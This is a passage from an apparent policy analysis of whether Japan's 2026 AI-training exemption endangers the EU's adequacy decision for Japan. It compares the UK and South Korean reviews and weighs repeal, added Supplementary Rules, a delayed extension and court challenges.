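Critics can reasonably reply that a right to object matters more when companies don't need consent, which is why Article 21 of the GDPR gives people that right when companies rely on legitimate interests. Japan has removed the consent requirement for this kind of sharing without adding a right to opt out. The PPC could answer this criticism by adding an opt-out for European data to the Supplementary Rules, without new legislation from the Diet.

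#### Limited penalties

The surcharge is small by European standards, but it adds to penalties that were almost negligible when the Commission made its decision. According to the PPC secretariat's summary of March 2026, the reform also relaxes the conditions for issuing orders, so that the PPC can act faster, and creates a new offence of obtaining personal information by fraud. It is hard to argue that stronger enforcement makes Japan's data protection less adequate.

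However, the Court asks whether protection works in practice, and Japan is more vulnerable on that point because the PPC had opened no investigations under the Supplementary Rules by the 2023 review. The exemption will make breaches of those rules easier to commit and harder to notice, since a developer may receive European and Japanese records in the same file. The next review may depend more on whether the PPC has carried out the random checks it was considering in 2023 than on the size of the surcharge.

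#### The EU's own changes

The Commission compares Japan's law with current EU law, which the Digital Omnibus may soon make more favourable to AI developers. If the GDPR gained a legal basis for AI training and an exception for leftover sensitive data, the gap between the two systems would narrow. The Commission would also find it awkward to criticise Japan for easing its rules on AI while proposing to ease its own. The PPC has noticed the connection and mentions gathering information on the Omnibus in its review sheet.

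The proposed GDPR changes help Japan only to a limited extent. They aren't law, and they would keep the balancing test. The EU's Court of Justice also derives the standard for adequacy partly from the Charter of Fundamental Rights, which ordinary legislation can't change, so the Court could demand more of Japan than the Commission does.

### How the Commission treated the UK and South Korea

The Commission has recently judged two countries whose laws changed after it found them adequate. Both kept their status.

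#### The United Kingdom

The UK loosened its version of the GDPR in June 2025 through the Data (Use and Access) Act. The act lets organisations skip the balancing test when they use data for a listed "recognised legitimate interest", such as preventing crime or protecting children. It relaxed the limits on fully automated decisions that don't involve sensitive data, and made clear that commercial research can count as scientific research.

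The UK's adequacy decisions were due to expire in June 2025, while Parliament was still working on the bill. The Commission extended them for six months so it could assess "a stable legal framework", as Commissioner McGrath put it in a statement quoted by EUbusiness. In July it concluded that the new law was still essentially equivalent to the EU's, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission starts process to maintain free and safe data flows*. It renewed the decisions on 19 December, and they now expire at the end of 2031, according to CADE Project's *Commission renews data adequacy decisions enabling personal data flows*.

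The most useful point for Japan is that the Commission accepted a law that removes the balancing test for certain purposes, and so did not require an individual assessment of every use without consent.

The UK's renewal shows that a country doesn't automatically lose its status by loosening its law, but it isn't strong evidence that the Commission would accept sharing named medical records without consent. The UK's list consists mainly of public interests, and training a commercial model isn't among them. British companies also still need a separate condition, much like an Article 9 exception, to use health data. And the UK started from a near-copy of the GDPR, so it could relax several rules and still be closer to EU law than Japan has ever been.

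#### South Korea

South Korea is closer to Japan in substance. Its Personal Information Protection Act lets organisations use and share pseudonymised data without consent for statistics, scientific research and public archives. The Commission's adequacy decision for South Korea, like its decision for Japan, depends on Supplementary Rules. One of South Korea's rules defined when organisations could use the special exemptions for pseudonymised data.

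The European Commission concluded in its *First review of the functioning of the adequacy decision*, dated 23 July 2026, that South Korea's protection remained adequate. But the amendments it was reviewing had mostly made the law stricter. Organisations now have to destroy pseudonymised data they no longer need and be more open about how they use such data. South Korea can revoke the Supplementary Rule on pseudonymised data because the law now covers the matter.

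The Commission also pointed to active enforcement by the Korean regulator, which had fined Google and Meta for collecting data illegally and investigated DeepSeek's transfers abroad. Even so, the Commission recommended random checks on compliance with the Supplementary Rules, as it had for Japan in 2023. It seems to regard a lack of such checks as something to improve rather than a reason to withdraw adequacy.

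In a statement on the review announced on 11 November, the EDPB welcomed the Korean amendments and supported moving to a four-year review cycle. Its chair, Anu Talus, said the changes had made processing easier for companies while keeping protection essentially equivalent. This suggests that the EDPB doesn't object to a country making data easier to use if other safeguards keep protection essentially equivalent.

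Neither the European Commission nor the EDPB dealt with AI training. The EDPB's comments on South Korea mention AI only when discussing a new right to refuse automated decisions or ask for an explanation. Yet the Korean regulator had issued guidelines on pseudonymised data in March 2026 that apply to AI providers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission adopted revised guidelines on processing of pseudonymised information*. The guidelines class use within an organisation as low risk and giving the data to someone else as medium or high risk. The European Commission's main report, published less than four months later, doesn't discuss them.

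The Korean case helps Japan because it shows that the Commission can accept a law that lets companies share data for statistics without consent, including for commercial purposes. But it also hurts Japan, because the Korean law requires companies to pseudonymise the data first, by replacing names with codes, and Japan's government refused to make that a general condition. If the PPC's rules required this step before companies shared European data, Japan could rely on the Korean precedent much more confidently.

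### What could happen to the decision

#### Repeal or suspension

The Commission appears never to have repealed an adequacy decision because a country's law had weakened. The EU's Court of Justice struck down both Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield. In January 2024 the Commission confirmed all 11 adequacy decisions made before the GDPR, and it has been adding countries since. Brazil joined the list in January 2026, and the European Commission's *Joint press statement by Michael McGrath* (2026), from 16 November, reports progress towards an arrangement with Kenya.

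Japan's adequacy decision also has no expiry date, so it will stay in force unless the Commission acts to end it. The UK's decisions, by contrast, would have lapsed if the Commission had not acted. Repeal would also weaken the EU's influence, because Japan has its Supplementary Rules only because of the adequacy decision. European data would still reach Japan, but its protection would depend on contracts between companies.

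Repeal would become a serious possibility if the PPC decided that the exemption overrides the Supplementary Rules and refused to change them, or if companies ignored the rules and the PPC did nothing. The recitals of the 2019 decision treat poor compliance or enforcement as grounds for starting the procedure to suspend or repeal it. Even then, the Commission would first have to ask Japan to fix the problem. It could also suspend only part of the decision, for example by excluding health data.

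#### Added conditions

The most likely formal response is extra protection for European data, because that is how the Commission and the PPC handled pseudonymised information. The PPC added a limit for European data in 2023, and the Commission published its favourable review less than three weeks later.

For the statistics exemption, a new rule could confirm that companies may share European data only for the purpose for which they received it, which would mostly settle an existing uncertainty. It could also bar them from using models trained on that data to support decisions about particular people, which would prevent the developer in Osaka from using European records to train a model that scores job applicants. Or it could require companies to pseudonymise the data before sharing it.

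The PPC could make such a rule itself, which would be much faster than asking the Commission to amend its decision. The burden would fall on Japanese companies, many of which would probably exclude European records altogether. Losing 80,000 bookings out of two million would do little harm to a forecasting model, but losing even a few dozen European patients might weaken a hospital's study of a rare disease.

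Some people in Japan might object to a rule that protects French patients more than Japanese patients. The Supplementary Rules already do this for pseudonymised data, and Japan has twice responded to such differences by extending a European protection to everyone.

#### A delayed extension

The extension of Japan's adequacy status to universities and public bodies may already be late. It doesn't seem to be in force more than a year after the talks on academia ended in September 2025, whereas the whole formal procedure for Brazil took less than five months from the request for an opinion.

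The amendment isn't an obvious cause of the delay, which began before the Cabinet approved the bill. The EU and Japan may want to adopt both parts of the extension together, and the public-sector talks were still open in April 2026. No official seems to have linked the delay to the exemption.

But the amendment gives the Commission good reasons to wait. The 2026 act changes the academic research exception to expressly count hospitals as research institutions, so the law on research now differs somewhat from the one the two sides discussed in 2025. The statistics exemption also allows companies to share data with public bodies, which matters for an extension to the public sector. The upper house has asked for new guidelines on medical data. The Commission waited for a stable law before judging the UK, and it could reasonably do the same here.

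Horizon Europe is a reason to extend the adequacy decision before 2028. The programme's current budget runs only to 2027, so a 2028 extension would do little to help researchers applying for grants, although projects that have already won funding will continue for years. The Commission could extend the decision to academia first, and to the public sector after the PPC has finished its rules.

#### A court challenge

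Privacy campaigners could try to have the 2019 adequacy decision struck down without waiting for the Commission. The deadline for challenging it directly has passed, but a person whose data has gone to Japan can complain to a national regulator. If the complaint seems well founded, the regulator must be able to take it to a national court, which can refer the question to the Court of Justice. Only the Court of Justice can declare the decision invalid.

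The Court of Justice held in the first Schrems case that, when it reviews an adequacy decision, it must consider developments since the Commission adopted it. The 2026 amendment would therefore be relevant even though Japan's adequacy decision is from 2019. If the Court struck that decision down, companies might have no time to adapt, since it gave them no grace period when it struck down the EU-US Privacy Shield in 2020.

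A challenge would take years. Schrems first complained about Facebook in June 2013, and the Court did not rule until October 2015. Both of his victories concerned government surveillance, so the Court would have to apply the standard in a new area if the case were about companies training AI models. The Court has been strict about sensitive data within the EU, which would help the challenger. The Supplementary Rules would help the Commission, especially if the PPC had clarified them by then.

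Opponents could also challenge an extension directly, as a new decision, for about two months after its publication. They would have to show that it affects them directly, which most campaign groups can't do. In September 2025 the EU's General Court dismissed a direct challenge by the French politician Philippe Latombe to the current arrangement with the United States.

No challenge to the EU's adequacy decision for Japan over the exemption is publicly known, and there is little to challenge until the exemption takes effect. After that, someone in Europe who wanted to bring a challenge would have to discover that a Japanese company had shared their data, perhaps from a public notice in Japanese.
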